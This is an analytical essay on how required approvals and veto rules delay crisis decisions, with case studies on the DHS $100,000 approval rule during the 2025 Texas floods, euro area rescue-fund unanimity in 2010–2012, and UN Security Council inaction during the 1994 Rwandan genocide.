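Veto player theory can explain this if, as in the earthquake example, almost any action seemed better than none. Plümper and Neumayer give two other reasons. Governments knew too little about the virus to choose carefully between policies, and voters rallied behind whoever was in power, so opposition parties had little to gain by objecting. In most countries parliament hardly debated the measures, and nearly every federation moved power to the central government. Many governments had in effect suspended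 their usual checks, so a count of veto players based on the constitution would have been too high for March 2020.

The disagreements returned once people had time to see the downsides of the restrictions. By then lockdown was the existing policy, so changing it required the consent of everyone who still had an effective veto. Governments may therefore find it easier to start an emergency measure than to agree on how to end it.

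*Policy performance in crisis* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2025) found that, in a sample of 80 countries, those whose regions had more power recorded more COVID-19 cases and deaths per person in 2020. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of coordinating many governments. However, it measures recorded cases and deaths, not how long governments took to decide, and the figures also depend on how much each country tested.

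### The $100,000 rule and the Texas floods

A rule at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows how much delay a single approval can cause. On June 11, 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem ordered that every grant or contract above $100,000 have her personal approval. The order applied to the whole department, including FEMA. One current FEMA official said that spending above this amount "is basically everything" in a large disaster.

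Minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee analyzed an internal list, provided by whistleblowers, of FEMA requests from June to September 8, 2025.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 1,062 |
| Delayed or still pending | 1,034 (97%) |
| Average time to approval | Three weeks |
| Verbally approved by September 8 | About 13% |

The committee's *Peters and Kim Report Finds That DHS Secretary's Department-Wide Review Policy*, which presents an analysis by two Democratic senators, describes the review as ad hoc and without required deadlines. The list amounts to about 12 requests a day from one agency. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need two hours every day, including weekends, for that agency's requests alone.

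The analysis came from the Secretary's political opponents, and its summary doesn't compare the three weeks with how long similar requests took before the order. It therefore shows that requests waited, but not exactly how much of the wait the order caused. The average could also be too low if it leaves out requests that were still pending. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator whose state was still recovering from Hurricane Helene, also criticized Noem, a member of his own party, telling her at a hearing, "You've failed at FEMA."

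The rule had its first serious test after three weeks, when flash floods struck central Texas on July 4 and killed more than 100 people. Sacks and Natanson, in *Budget limits at DHS delayed FEMA’s Texas deployment, officials say*, pieced together the federal response from documents and interviews with a dozen current and former FEMA employees, who spoke anonymously:

1. Governor Greg Abbott formally asked for federal help on Saturday evening, July 5.
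2. President Trump signed the disaster declaration on Sunday.
3. DHS approved the deployment of search and rescue teams on Monday afternoon.
4. Three teams arrived on Tuesday, four days after the flood.

The approval accounts for about one day of delay, counting from the declaration. The rule may have added another day if FEMA would otherwise have sent the teams before the declaration. After the Maui wildfires of August 2023, specialized teams arrived on the day President Biden signed the declaration, two days after the fires. Other contracts in Texas took longer. Noem signed those for housing inspections, a call center and mental health services the following Thursday.

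It is not possible to tell from this timeline whether the delay caused any deaths, or how many. Flash floods kill quickly, and Texas is one of the best-prepared states. Still, FEMA staff thought the delay was unusual. One veteran official said that approvals during a response must take minutes or hours and that "anything longer will result in deaths".

The department rejected the criticism. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said that DHS had decentralized some of FEMA's functions without weakening its response and had sent other officials to help Texas. She added that the department was replacing older procedures that had failed Americans in emergencies for decades. FEMA also has a record of mismanaging money, so closer checks were not unreasonable in themselves. But another approval is worthwhile only if the bad spending it prevents outweighs the harm from delaying good spending, and the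 Senate staff's figures measure only the delays.

A new Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repealed the rule on April 1, 2026, about a week after taking office. A spokesperson said he had "re-evaluated the contract processes" to serve taxpayers efficiently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026), about $2.2 billion for recovery and disaster prevention was awaiting approval that day. Two other obstacles to paying it out were the department's funding shutdown, then in its 46th day, and FEMA's disaster fund, which was running low. The senators also argued that the rule had broken the law Congress passed after Katrina.

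### How well the number of approvals predicts delay

The number of required approvals alone predicts delay poorly. FDA approved CDC's first COVID-19 test one day after receiving the complete application, while a single approval at DHS took three weeks on average. FEMA's request for two helicopters before Katrina went through most of the Pentagon's long approval process in 26 hours. In March 2023, American officials obtained several approvals for a bank rescue in one weekend. These are only a few cases, and the actions differed greatly, but the mismatches between approvals and delay are too large for the number to be a useful rule of thumb.

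The number of required approvals matters most when they are sought one after another without a deadline. Each additional approver then adds a full waiting time, and may be traveling or overloaded. Each adds less delay when all the approvers receive the request at the same time. One official who is expected to clear a dozen requests a day is more likely to cause delay than several who have little else to do.

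When approvers represent different interests, the first question is whether each of them prefers some available action to the existing policy. If one does not, a faster procedure will only bring that approver's refusal sooner. If they all want to act but disagree about who should pay, the delay depends on how much waiting hurts each of them, and an approver who is protected from the crisis can hold out for a long time.

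A planner who cannot remove approvals can often still set a deadline. In the example of eight approvals, asking everyone at once with a six-hour limit takes no more than six hours, while two approvals in sequence without a limit take 12 hours on average. But silence then counts as consent, so some plans will go ahead unchecked. That risk is reasonable for sending rescue teams, which can turn back, but much worse for an irreversible action.

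## Unanimity rules in the euro area crisis, 2010–2012

Between 2010 and 2012, several euro area countries could no longer borrow at rates they could afford, and the other members had to decide under a unanimity rule whether to rescue them. They could not realistically treat silence as consent, because each approval committed a country's taxpayers to billions of euros.

A government that borrows in a currency it does not control can face a run on its bonds, much as a bank can face a run on its deposits. In *Managing a Fragile Eurozone*, De Grauwe (2011) compared Spain with Britain. If investors fear a British default and sell their bonds, the pounds stay in the British money market, and the government can make the Bank of England buy its debt as a last resort. Investors who sell Spanish bonds can move the euros to Germany, and Spain cannot order the European Central Bank (ECB) to buy its debt.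 Spain's interest rate then rises, which makes a default more likely. For a government that owes 70 percent of GDP, a rise in the interest rate from 4 to 7 percent increases annual interest payments from 2.8 to 4.9 percent of GDP once all the debt has been refinanced. Spain was paying about two percentage points more than Britain on ten-year bonds, although it owed less relative to its economy. In *Self-Fulfilling Crises in the Eurozone*, De Grauwe and Ji (2012) found that a significant part of the rise in such gaps in 2010–11 was unconnected to rising debt.

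### Who had to agree to a rescue

In May 2010 the euro governments set up a temporary rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). It borrowed on the markets against their guarantees and lent the money to countries in trouble. Sauer and Van Roosebeke (2011) describe its rules in *Reform of the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF)*. The countries that guaranteed a loan had to agree unanimously on whether to grant it, on its terms, and later on whether the borrower had kept to them. Every euro country also had to approve any change to what the fund could do through its own national procedure, usually a vote in parliament.

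Germany provided about 27 percent of the guarantees, so its constitutional court had a say in practice too. On September 7, 2011, the court allowed the first rescues but required the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, to approve any future guarantee in advance (Federal Constitutional Court, press release, *Constitutional complaints lodged against aid measures for Greece*, 2011). German law had previously required the government only to try to reach agreement with the committee. Breidthardt (2011), in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts*, noted that the change could make it harder to respond swiftly. The Bundestag tried to save time by letting a panel of nine members approve urgent or confidential aid, but the court suspended the panel in October and later restricted it to decisions about buying bonds from investors.

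### The 84 days it took to widen the fund

On July 21, 2011, as investors sold Italian and Spanish bonds, the leaders agreed to give the fund new powers. According to the Council of the EU's *Statement by the Heads of State or Government of the Euro Area* (2011), it could open precautionary credit lines, lend governments money to strengthen their banks, and buy government bonds from investors. Buying bonds would require the ECB to find that market conditions were exceptional and then the "mutual agreement" of the member states. The leaders therefore needed unanimity both to create the bond-buying power and to use it.

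The yields below are Eurostat's monthly averages for ten-year bonds.

| Month in 2011 | Progress of the decision | Spain | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Leaders agree to widen the fund | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| August | Officials draft the amendment; the ECB starts buying Spanish and Italian bonds | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| September | Ministers sign; Finland and Germany approve | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| October | Slovakia rejects the amendment on the 11th and approves it on the 13th | 5.3% | 6.0% |
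| November | The fund prepares to use its new powers | 6.2% | 7.1% |

Much of the delay came before the parliaments voted. Ireland's finance minister told the Oireachtas (2011), the Irish parliament, that he had signed the amendment on September 8, seven weeks after the summit. The remaining approvals took five more weeks. The parliaments could vote in any order, so the timing depended only on the slowest. After the German vote on September 29, Eurasia Review's *German Ratification Turns Spotlight On Slovakia* listed six countries that had yet to approve it. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the European Commission expected all 17 approvals by mid-October, and they were complete by then.

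Slovakia was responsible for about 1 percent of the guarantees. One of its four governing parties, Freedom and Solidarity, opposed the larger fund, so Prime Minister Iveta Radičová tied the vote to her government's survival. The first vote failed, with 55 in favor and nine against in a chamber of 150 (Santa and Lopatka, 2011, *Slovak parliament rejects euro rescue fund in first vote*). Most of the other members were absent or did not register a vote. The largest opposition party, Smer, supported the fund but wanted to break up the coalition, according to *Slovakia*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The day after the vote, Smer agreed to vote yes in exchange for early elections, and the amendment passed a day later.

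The Slovak rejection therefore accounted for two of the 84 days. Monthly averages cannot show the effect of a two-day delay, but Italy's bond yield rose most after the approval. Italian politics contributed to that rise, and so did the size of the fund, which could lend €440 billion when Italy alone owed about €1.9 trillion. In October the leaders devised two schemes to increase the fund's capacity up to fivefold. By the time the schemes were ready in February 2012, the fund's managers thought doubling or tripling its capacity was more realistic, and nobody ever used the schemes. The fund never bought bonds from investors either, although its new power to lend governments money for their banks proved useful when Spain needed it in 2012.

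### The central bank's promise

The ECB's Governing Council decides by simple majority. In 2012 it had 23 members: the six members of the bank's executive board and the governors of the euro area's 17 national central banks. Each had one vote, so the vote of Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, counted no more than that of the governor of Malta's central bank.

On July 26, 2012, Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, told investors in London that the bank would, within its mandate, do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (*Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, Draghi, 2012). He argued that part of what Spain and Italy paid to borrow reflected fears that they would leave the euro, and that this fell within the ECB's mandate where it kept the bank's interest rates from reaching the economy. Spain's ten-year yield, which had just reached a record 7.6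 percent, fell back to 7 percent (*ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi*, BBC News, 2012).

Six weeks later the Governing Council adopted a program called Outright Monetary Transactions. Draghi and Constâncio (2012) set out its terms in *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*. The ECB could buy bonds with one to three years left to run, and it set no limit in advance on the amount. It would publish what it held and claim no priority over other creditors. One member voted against it. Draghi would not name the dissenter, but the Bundesbank made its opposition public.

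Spain's average yield fell from 6.8 percent in July to 5.9 percent in September and 5.3 percent in December, while Italy's fell from 6.0 to 5.3 and then 4.5 percent. The ECB has never bought any bonds under the program. De Grauwe's account of the run explains how a promise alone could lower yields, since investors who know that a buyer with unlimited money is waiting have less reason to sell before everyone else does. Other events may have helped, including the leaders' agreement in June on a common bank supervisor, but they cannot easily explain the fall on the day of the speech.

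### Voting rule, independence or money

The ECB took 42 days to turn the speech into a program, half the time the governments had taken to widen their fund. The voting rule explains part of the difference, because Weidmann could have blocked the program alone under a unanimity rule.

But the ECB had the same majority rule when it bought bonds in May 2010 and August 2011, and those purchases did not end the crisis. In 2012 it changed the terms, mainly by dropping any fixed limit and making countries accept conditions first. No vote among governments could have produced an equally convincing promise, because their fund had a ceiling, whereas the ECB can create euros. The ceiling also depended on the guarantors' own credit. Sauer and Van Roosebeke calculated that if France lost its top rating, the amount the fund could lend on the best terms would fall from €440 billion to €286 billion. One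 of the main agencies downgraded France from that rating three months later.

The European Central Bank's independence also mattered. If finance ministers had voted by majority in 2011, the German minister would still have needed the Bundestag's consent. Majority voting would have given governments the same small fund slightly sooner, by avoiding the two days lost in Slovakia and perhaps the time spent on Finland's demand for collateral for its loans.

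The ECB decided by majority vote, but it was also slow. It could have offered its unlimited bond-buying program of 2012 two years earlier, and Spain and Italy had been seeking its help for months, according to Reuters' *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act* (2012). Governments preferred a rescue by the ECB because it needed no votes in parliament, while the ECB feared that buying bonds would let governments avoid reform. Responsibility was diffused between the institutions because each side could reasonably expect the other to act. The 2012 program did not fully solve this problem, since the ECB would buy a country's bonds only after that country had joined a rescue program, which the other governments had to approve.

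### Ways around a unanimity rule

An ordinary change to the EU's treaties needs the consent of every member state. In March 2011 EU leaders adopted a short amendment confirming that euro countries could set up a permanent rescue fund. The amendment took effect in May 2013, after the Czech Republic became the last country to ratify it.

The euro governments created their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), through a separate treaty outside EU law. Vítor Gaspar, a former finance minister of Portugal, said in the ESM's official history that creating an EU institution would have taken "much, much longer". Marco Buti, a senior Commission official, said that governments and parliaments also felt they had more "capacity to stop" a fund of this kind. The treaty was to enter into force once countries with 90 percent of the capital had ratified it, so no small member could hold it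 up alone. Germany's share was large enough to do so, and the start slipped from July to October 2012 while the German constitutional court considered complaints.

The Fiscal Compact commits its members to nearly balanced budgets. Britain had refused to put these rules into the EU treaties, so 25 of the 27 member states signed it as a separate treaty in March 2012. It entered into force in January 2013, after 12 euro countries had ratified it. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Ratification Table* (2013) shows that six signatories had still not ratified it two months later, but this delayed only their own participation. Willing countries can go ahead alone in this way unless they need money from a country that refuses.

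The ESM's emergency vote addresses the harder problem of granting a loan against a member's wishes. The first version of the ESM treaty required unanimity for every loan. As ESM's *Meeting at the opera* recounts, leaders added the exception in December 2011. If the Commission and the ECB both conclude that the euro area's economic and financial sustainability is under threat and that aid is urgent, 85 percent of the votes cast is enough. Votes are proportional to capital, so opponents need more than 15 percent to block a loan. The fund's original capital shares give these results if everyone votes:

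| Members voting no | Share of votes | Can they block emergency aid? |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 0.8% | No |
| Slovakia, Estonia, Finland, Austria and the Netherlands | 11.3% | No |
| Italy | 17.9% | Yes |
| France | 20.4% | Yes |
| Germany | 27.1% | Yes |

When the fund approves a loan this way, it must also set money aside in an emergency reserve (ESM, 2014).

Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's finance minister, said he could not support the fund without a German veto, because he answered to parliament for taxpayers' money. Small countries lost their veto, and Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws are constitutional, objected that other countries could now commit Estonian money without the approval of Estonia's parliament. The Estonian Supreme Court rejected the challenge by ten votes to nine in July 2012, according to *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism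 in Estonia*.

The fund has apparently never used the emergency vote. Benjamin Angel, the Commission official who drafted the first version of the treaty, said so in about 2019, and the fund has started no new country program since Greece's in 2015. The vote may still have had some effect, since a small government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. Governments later agreed to extend a similar procedure to a reserve for failing banks, but every member had to ratify the treaty amendment this required. Italy's parliament rejected it in December 2023, after all the other members had approved it.

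### The joint-decision trap and "failing forward"

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described the general problem in his 1988 article "The Joint-Decision Trap", which compared German federalism with the European Community. In his account, the problem arises when central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments and that agreement has to be unanimous or nearly so. If governments fail to agree on a new policy, the old one continues, even when most of them have come to think it is bad. Changing the voting rule is also hard, because the governments that benefit from their veto would have to give it up. This point distinguishes Scharpf's argument from veto player theory, which mostly takes the rules as given.

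Within 30 months, however, euro area governments created a fund, widened it, replaced it with a permanent one and removed the small members' veto in emergencies. Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier offered an explanation in their 2016 article "Failing Forward?". In a crisis, governments with different interests agree on the least that all of them can accept. This stops the immediate collapse but leaves gaps that contribute to the next crisis, which produces another partial reform.

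The sequence from 2010 to 2012 fits this account well. The temporary fund was too small and had too few powers. The leaders gave it more powers in July 2011, but by October they were looking for ways to enlarge it. Still, the theory is hard to test, because almost any reform looks incomplete once another crisis follows, and because the theory was developed in light of this one. Scharpf's trap remains visible in what did not change, such as the vetoes of the three largest members.

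### Delay as a bargaining tool

Some of this delay was deliberate. Sauer and Van Roosebeke defended the unanimity rule in October 2011, arguing that cheap loans without reforms would prolong the crisis and that buying a country's bonds would reduce the pressure on that country to change. On this view, creditors who held out were bargaining over conditions, and high yields gave borrowers a reason to accept them.

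Events in Italy give this argument some support. After the ECB began buying Italian bonds in August 2011, Silvio Berlusconi's government weakened the austerity package it had just announced. In November, with yields above 7 percent, Berlusconi resigned, and his successor passed a major pension reform within weeks. Draghi also accepted part of the argument, saying that bond purchases without conditions would not be effective and that the ECB would lose its independence by making them.

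But pressure from bond markets is a crude tool. If De Grauwe and Ji are right, investors were partly punishing countries for other investors' fears, which no reform could remove quickly. Strict loan terms could also do harm. De Grauwe pointed out that the fund charged Ireland almost 6 percent, which made its deficit harder to cut and signaled that the lenders expected trouble. Leaders lowered the rate to about 3.5 percent at the July 2011 summit.

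The argument also applies to only some of the holdouts. Finland was bargaining over the terms of aid, and Germany's court was protecting parliament's control of the budget. Both were defending something the rescue put at risk. In Slovakia, the party with the deciding votes already supported the fund, and it used the euro area's deadline to secure an early election. Borrowers faced no tougher conditions as a result. A unanimity rule gives this kind of bargaining power to anyone who can block a decision at home, whether or not they object to it.

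The bargaining between creditors and borrowers was partly a war of attrition over who would pay. It also hurt countries outside the euro, which had no vote but suffered from the same market turmoil.

### Majority voting in 2025 and 2026

The EU has since avoided the need for unanimity within its own law by using Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets governments adopt emergency economic measures by qualified majority. This requires at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Governments had already used the article in May 2010 for a €60 billion loan facility that accompanied the first rescue fund. *EU Emergency*, by Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley, examines its use in crises.

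On December 12, 2025, EU governments decided by majority vote to keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money frozen, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against. The freeze had depended on sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so a single refusal could have released the money.

A week later the leaders failed to agree on lending the frozen money to Ukraine. Supporters of the loan believed they could adopt it by majority too. But most of the money was in Belgium, which feared it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the EU, and the others were unwilling to outvote the country that would carry most of the risk. They chose to borrow €90 billion jointly instead, without requiring Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic to share the cost. Governments can therefore keep seeking consensus where the law allows a majority vote, at least when they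 need the objecting country's cooperation.

Governments have also reduced how often some vetoes can be used. In September 2026 they agreed to a 36-month extension of sanctions on individuals and organizations accused of undermining Ukraine, according to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026). Previous extensions had lasted six months. A government that wants to block a renewal will have to wait until 2029.

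Other changes are still proposals. Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported a joint appeal in September 2026. In October, the Commission took up the idea of majority votes for parts of membership talks, according to DTT-NET's *EU Commission picks up old idea of Germany, France, Slovenia and EP* (2026). EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) defends a government's right to refuse a common position it considers contrary to its vital interests. In EUalive's *CFSP* (2026), Jan Muś argues that the veto is a symptom of deeper differences between member states, which would remain without it. Governments would have to agree unanimously to replace the veto with majority voting in foreign policy.

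## Security Council inaction during the Rwandan genocide

The UN Security Council, unlike the euro area's rescue fund, can act without unanimity. A substantive resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain without blocking it. But the Council has no troops of its own. When it authorizes a peacekeeping force, the Secretary-General has to ask governments for soldiers, and any government may refuse.

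In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The Security Council's practice of seeking consensus and governments' unwillingness to commit soldiers explain why so little was done much better than the Council's voting rule does. No veto blocked action, and the Council passed several resolutions on Rwanda that spring, most of them unanimously.

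The Council already had a peacekeeping force in the country, the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), with 2,500 troops under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire. It had sent the force to help carry out a peace agreement that the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, signed in August 1993. The UN's independent inquiry, published in 1999, found that Dallaire's planning team had wanted 4,500 troops. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff in New York, asked for fewer because it expected the Council to refuse that many. The United States had suggested sending a symbolic 100.

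### The warning of January 1994

On January 11 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant from the Interahamwe, a militia tied to the president's party. The man had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill some of UNAMIR's Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw, and he offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire said he would act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on protecting the informant.

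In reply, the office of Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, ruled out a raid as beyond UNAMIR's mandate and warned against anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". It told Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the UN's civilian head in Rwanda, to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana instead. They did, and also confronted leaders of his party. Booh Booh then heard that the party's president had ordered his people to distribute weapons faster.

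The cable looks decisive now because everything the informant had said came true three months later, as Frontline's *The Warning That Was Ignored* points out. But in January, Dallaire himself thought the tip might be a trap, and the National Security Archive (2014) later found no reliable evidence that the informant was the top-level trainer he claimed to be. The Council had left weapons recovery out of UNAMIR's mandate, so the inquiry did not fault Annan's office for forbidding the raid.

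It did fault what happened next. Annan and his deputy, Iqbal Riza, told neither Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali nor the Council about the cable, though the Belgian, French and United States embassies in Kigali heard of the threat. On February 2 Booh Booh asked permission to go after illegal weapons, and headquarters again insisted that UNAMIR could only support the Rwandan police. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the United States and other permanent members pressed Annan's department daily to avoid another failure like the one in Somalia. His staff therefore applied the mandate as they thought the Council wanted, while the Council lacked information that might have led it to change the mandate.

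### The decision to cut the force

On the evening of April 6 someone shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali. Within hours soldiers and militiamen were blocking roads and killing Tutsi and moderate politicians. The next day Rwandan soldiers killed the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers whom UNAMIR had sent to protect her.

| Date in 1994 | Event | Deaths, as estimated at the time |
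|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Dallaire sends his warning | |
| April 7 | Soldiers kill ten Belgian peacekeepers | |
| April 12 | Belgium tells Boutros-Ghali that it will withdraw | 20,000 |
| April 21 | The Council cuts UNAMIR to about 270 | 100,000 |
| April 29 | Boutros-Ghali asks the Council to reconsider | 200,000 |
| May 17 | The Council authorizes 5,500 troops | 200,000 to 500,000 |
| May 31 | The United States agrees to send armored vehicles | 250,000 to 500,000 |
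| June 19 | The vehicles begin their journey; UNAMIR has 503 troops | |
| June 22 | The Council authorizes a French-led operation | |
| July 18 | The RPF controls all of Rwanda except the French zone | |
| July 25 | UNAMIR has 550 troops | About 800,000 in total (1999 estimate) |

Some governments had the means to act quickly. Power (2001) recounts in *Bystanders to Genocide* that, starting on April 9, just over 1,000 French, Belgian and Italian soldiers flew into Kigali, helped to evacuate foreigners and left. On April 11, about 90 Belgian peacekeepers left a school where some 2,000 Rwandans had taken refuge with them. As the peacekeepers drove away, militiamen entered and killed most of the people inside.

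Belgium did not want to be the only country to withdraw from Rwanda. Its foreign minister asked the US State Department for "cover", and on April 15 Secretary of State Warren Christopher instructed the US ambassador to the UN to demand that all of UNAMIR withdraw. The National Security Archive has collected cables in which Annan and other countries' delegations reported this "bombshell".

The American position made sense only in light of Somalia. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu during a US hunt for a warlord whose forces had killed Pakistani peacekeepers. Officials concluded that Americans might have to rescue other countries' troops in Rwanda, so they opposed reinforcements from any country. President Clinton's staff were also finishing a directive that listed 16 factors to weigh before supporting or joining a peacekeeping mission, including American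 interests, cost and an exit strategy.

On April 13, Nigeria proposed strengthening UNAMIR on behalf of the Council's non-aligned members. African governments resisted a complete withdrawal, and the United States settled for a drastic cut, which Britain and Russia also supported. On April 21, all fifteen members voted for the cut. Nigeria said it preferred reinforcement but could not support it because the political will was lacking. Under the Council's consensus practice, members bargain in closed meetings, and a member that expects to lose often joins the majority without forcing a vote.

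The Council's rules favored the members who wanted UNAMIR to stay. On April 5 the Council had extended the mission's mandate by almost four months, so the mandate would have continued without a new resolution. Any permanent member could have vetoed the April 21 cut to the force, and any seven members could have blocked it by withholding their votes. A mandate alone would not have kept the Belgian troops in Rwanda, or the Bangladeshis, whose government was hinting that it might withdraw them too. Still, the Council's vote on April 21 was a decision to do less rather than a failure to decide.

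### Eighteen days for a mandate, a month for vehicles

Boutros-Ghali asked the Council on April 29 to reconsider and to think about using force. When members discussed this on May 3, none supported forceful action, and all wanted both Rwandan parties to consent to whatever the UN did. On May 6 the Council asked him for contingency plans but added that it did not expect firm recommendations.

By then Boutros-Ghali was waiting for African governments to offer troops, while they were waiting to learn how large the force would be, what it would cost and who would supply it. Nigeria's ambassador, the Council's president that month, called this a "chicken and egg" problem and warned that the Council could become a laughing stock.

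The United States proposed protected zones along Rwanda's borders, which it thought would require fewer troops. Dallaire objected that most of the Tutsi in danger were deep inside the country and could not get past the roadblocks. American diplomats also wanted the warring parties' consent and further Council decisions before most of the troops could deploy. France and New Zealand disliked that delay. On May 17, after hours of bargaining over the American amendments, the Council authorized 5,500 troops, 18 days after Boutros-Ghali's letter.

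Few governments offered any soldiers. Some African countries were willing if someone else paid for and equipped their troops, and for that the UN turned to the United States. On May 19 it asked for 50 armored personnel carriers. Power describes what followed:

1. The United States took until May 31 to agree to send the vehicles from Germany to Uganda.
2. American and UN officials then argued over whether they should have wheels or tracks, whether the UN would buy or lease them, and who would pay for shipping.
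3. Pentagon rules prevented the army from preparing the vehicles until someone had signed the contracts, and the Pentagon wanted $15 million for transport.
4. The White House stepped in in mid-June, and the vehicles set off on June 19, without radios or heavy machine guns.

The armored personnel carriers that the United States agreed to supply to UN peacekeepers in Rwanda arrived after the genocide was over. In the Foreign Service Journal (2019), a diplomat recalls a meeting in late May 1994 at which senior officials from several departments discussed what color to paint the vehicles. The United States had already agreed to help by then, so this part of the delay was decision paralysis. No senior official took charge of the request for almost a month.

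France moved much faster. On June 20 it formally offered to lead an operation with Senegal, and two days later the Council approved it by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan abstaining. The Council could therefore act despite the doubts of a third of its members when a government had troops ready. Those doubts were serious, because France had been the Rwandan government's main military patron and the RPF was hostile to the operation. The operation saved thousands of people in the southwest, but most of the genocide's victims were already dead. The inquiry regretted that the same soldiers had not been available to UNAMIR, which had spent more than a month looking for troops.

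### What reached the Council

Reports from Rwanda became milder on their way to the Council. On April 8 Dallaire and Booh Booh described a "very well planned, organized, deliberate and conducted campaign of terror". A week later the Council's president told the press that the immediate priority was a ceasefire between the government and the RPF, and did not mention the massacres. On May 6 UNAMIR drafted a mandate to take "effective and speedy measures to stop the killings". The paper that the Secretariat gave the Council on May 9 referred to "safe conditions for displaced and other persons in need".

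Part of the problem was who briefed the Security Council. Boutros-Ghali was away from New York for much of the genocide and rarely attended the Council's closed meetings. His representative briefed members on every subject from prepared notes, usually without the officials who followed Rwanda every day. Several non-permanent members realized they were dealing with genocide only because human rights groups told them.

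UNAMIR's own analysis was uneven too. In early March Dallaire discounted suggestions that a series of killings in Kigali were ethnically motivated, and after April 6 he and Booh Booh also concentrated on a ceasefire. But the large powers had other sources. Joyce Leader, the second-in-command at the US embassy, told Power that she knew by 8 a.m. on April 7 that killers were going door to door looking for Tutsi. Poor briefings are therefore a better excuse for New Zealand or the Czech Republic than for the United States or France.

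Rwanda had joined the Council in January 1994, and the government whose forces were carrying out the massacres kept the seat. Its vote blocked nothing, and the arms embargo of May 17 passed despite its opposition. Its diplomats did more harm by sitting in the closed meetings, where their presence made the Secretariat less frank and they could hear how little the other members wanted to do. Human Rights Watch found that the organizers of the genocide used the outside world's two weeks of inaction to argue that they would get away with it, which helped them recruit killers and silence dissenters.

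Governments also avoided the word "genocide". Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide is defined by an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, not by the number of dead. A Pentagon discussion paper of May 1 warned that a finding of genocide could commit the US government to "actually 'do something'", and officials feared that using the word and then doing nothing would damage American credibility. The legal duty to act was less definite than these concerns suggest. As the inquiry notes, the convention mainly requires states to pass laws against genocide and allows them to bring a case to the Council.

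On June 8 the Council settled on the phrase "acts of genocide" because China objected to "genocide" alone. US Secretary of State Warren Christopher accepted the word "genocide" two days later. Neither decision brought in troops, so avoiding the word was probably more a symptom of the unwillingness to act than a cause of it.

### What faster action could have achieved

Dallaire has long maintained that about 5,000 well-equipped troops could have stopped most of the killing. In 1997 a panel of senior officers examined his claim at a conference in Washington. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil, 1998) drew on their discussion and concluded that a modern force of 5,000, mostly from one country and sent between April 7 and 21, could have "significantly altered the outcome".

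The officers disagreed about how to use the force. Dallaire would have landed two battalions in Kigali and spread out from there, expecting the RPF to stop fighting once the genocide ended. Others doubted that the RPF would give up a war it was winning. They wanted the whole force to arrive at once and suppress violence by all sides, partly because soldiers would struggle to tell a massacre from a battle.

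The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* that troops sent as soon as Western leaders knew of a nationwide genocide could have saved at most one in four of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi victims. He estimated that perhaps 250,000 of them were already dead by April 21. He thought an intervention needed about 15,000 troops with 26,550 tons of equipment, which would take 33 days to airlift at 800 tons a day. Some units could have started work before the airlift finished, but he believed they would not have stopped the large massacres in the countryside until the fourth or fifth week. He estimated that this force would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi, and that a force of 6,000 that stayed away from the front lines would have saved about 100,000.

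| Premise | Dallaire and the panel | Kuperman |
|---|---|---|
| When leaders could have known | Early enough to have troops there by April 21 | About April 20 |
| How the killing spread | From the capital outwards | Almost everywhere within days |
| Troops needed | About 5,000 | About 15,000 to cover the whole country |
| How the killers would respond | Most would back down before a determined force | They would hurry to finish and to remove witnesses |

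Critics have mostly disputed Kuperman's date for when American officials could have known about the genocide. Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, replied that they knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal agenda had murdered Rwanda's legitimate authorities. She and Power have the stronger argument, but it changes the estimate of lives saved less than one might expect. If Clinton had sent the smaller force on April 8, it would have taken three weeks to take effect on Kuperman's schedule, or until April 29. By his count, about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, and 150,000 of them died later. Knowing earlier would therefore have raised the number saved from 100,000 to at most 150,000, unless the killers had changed their behavior before the troops were in place.

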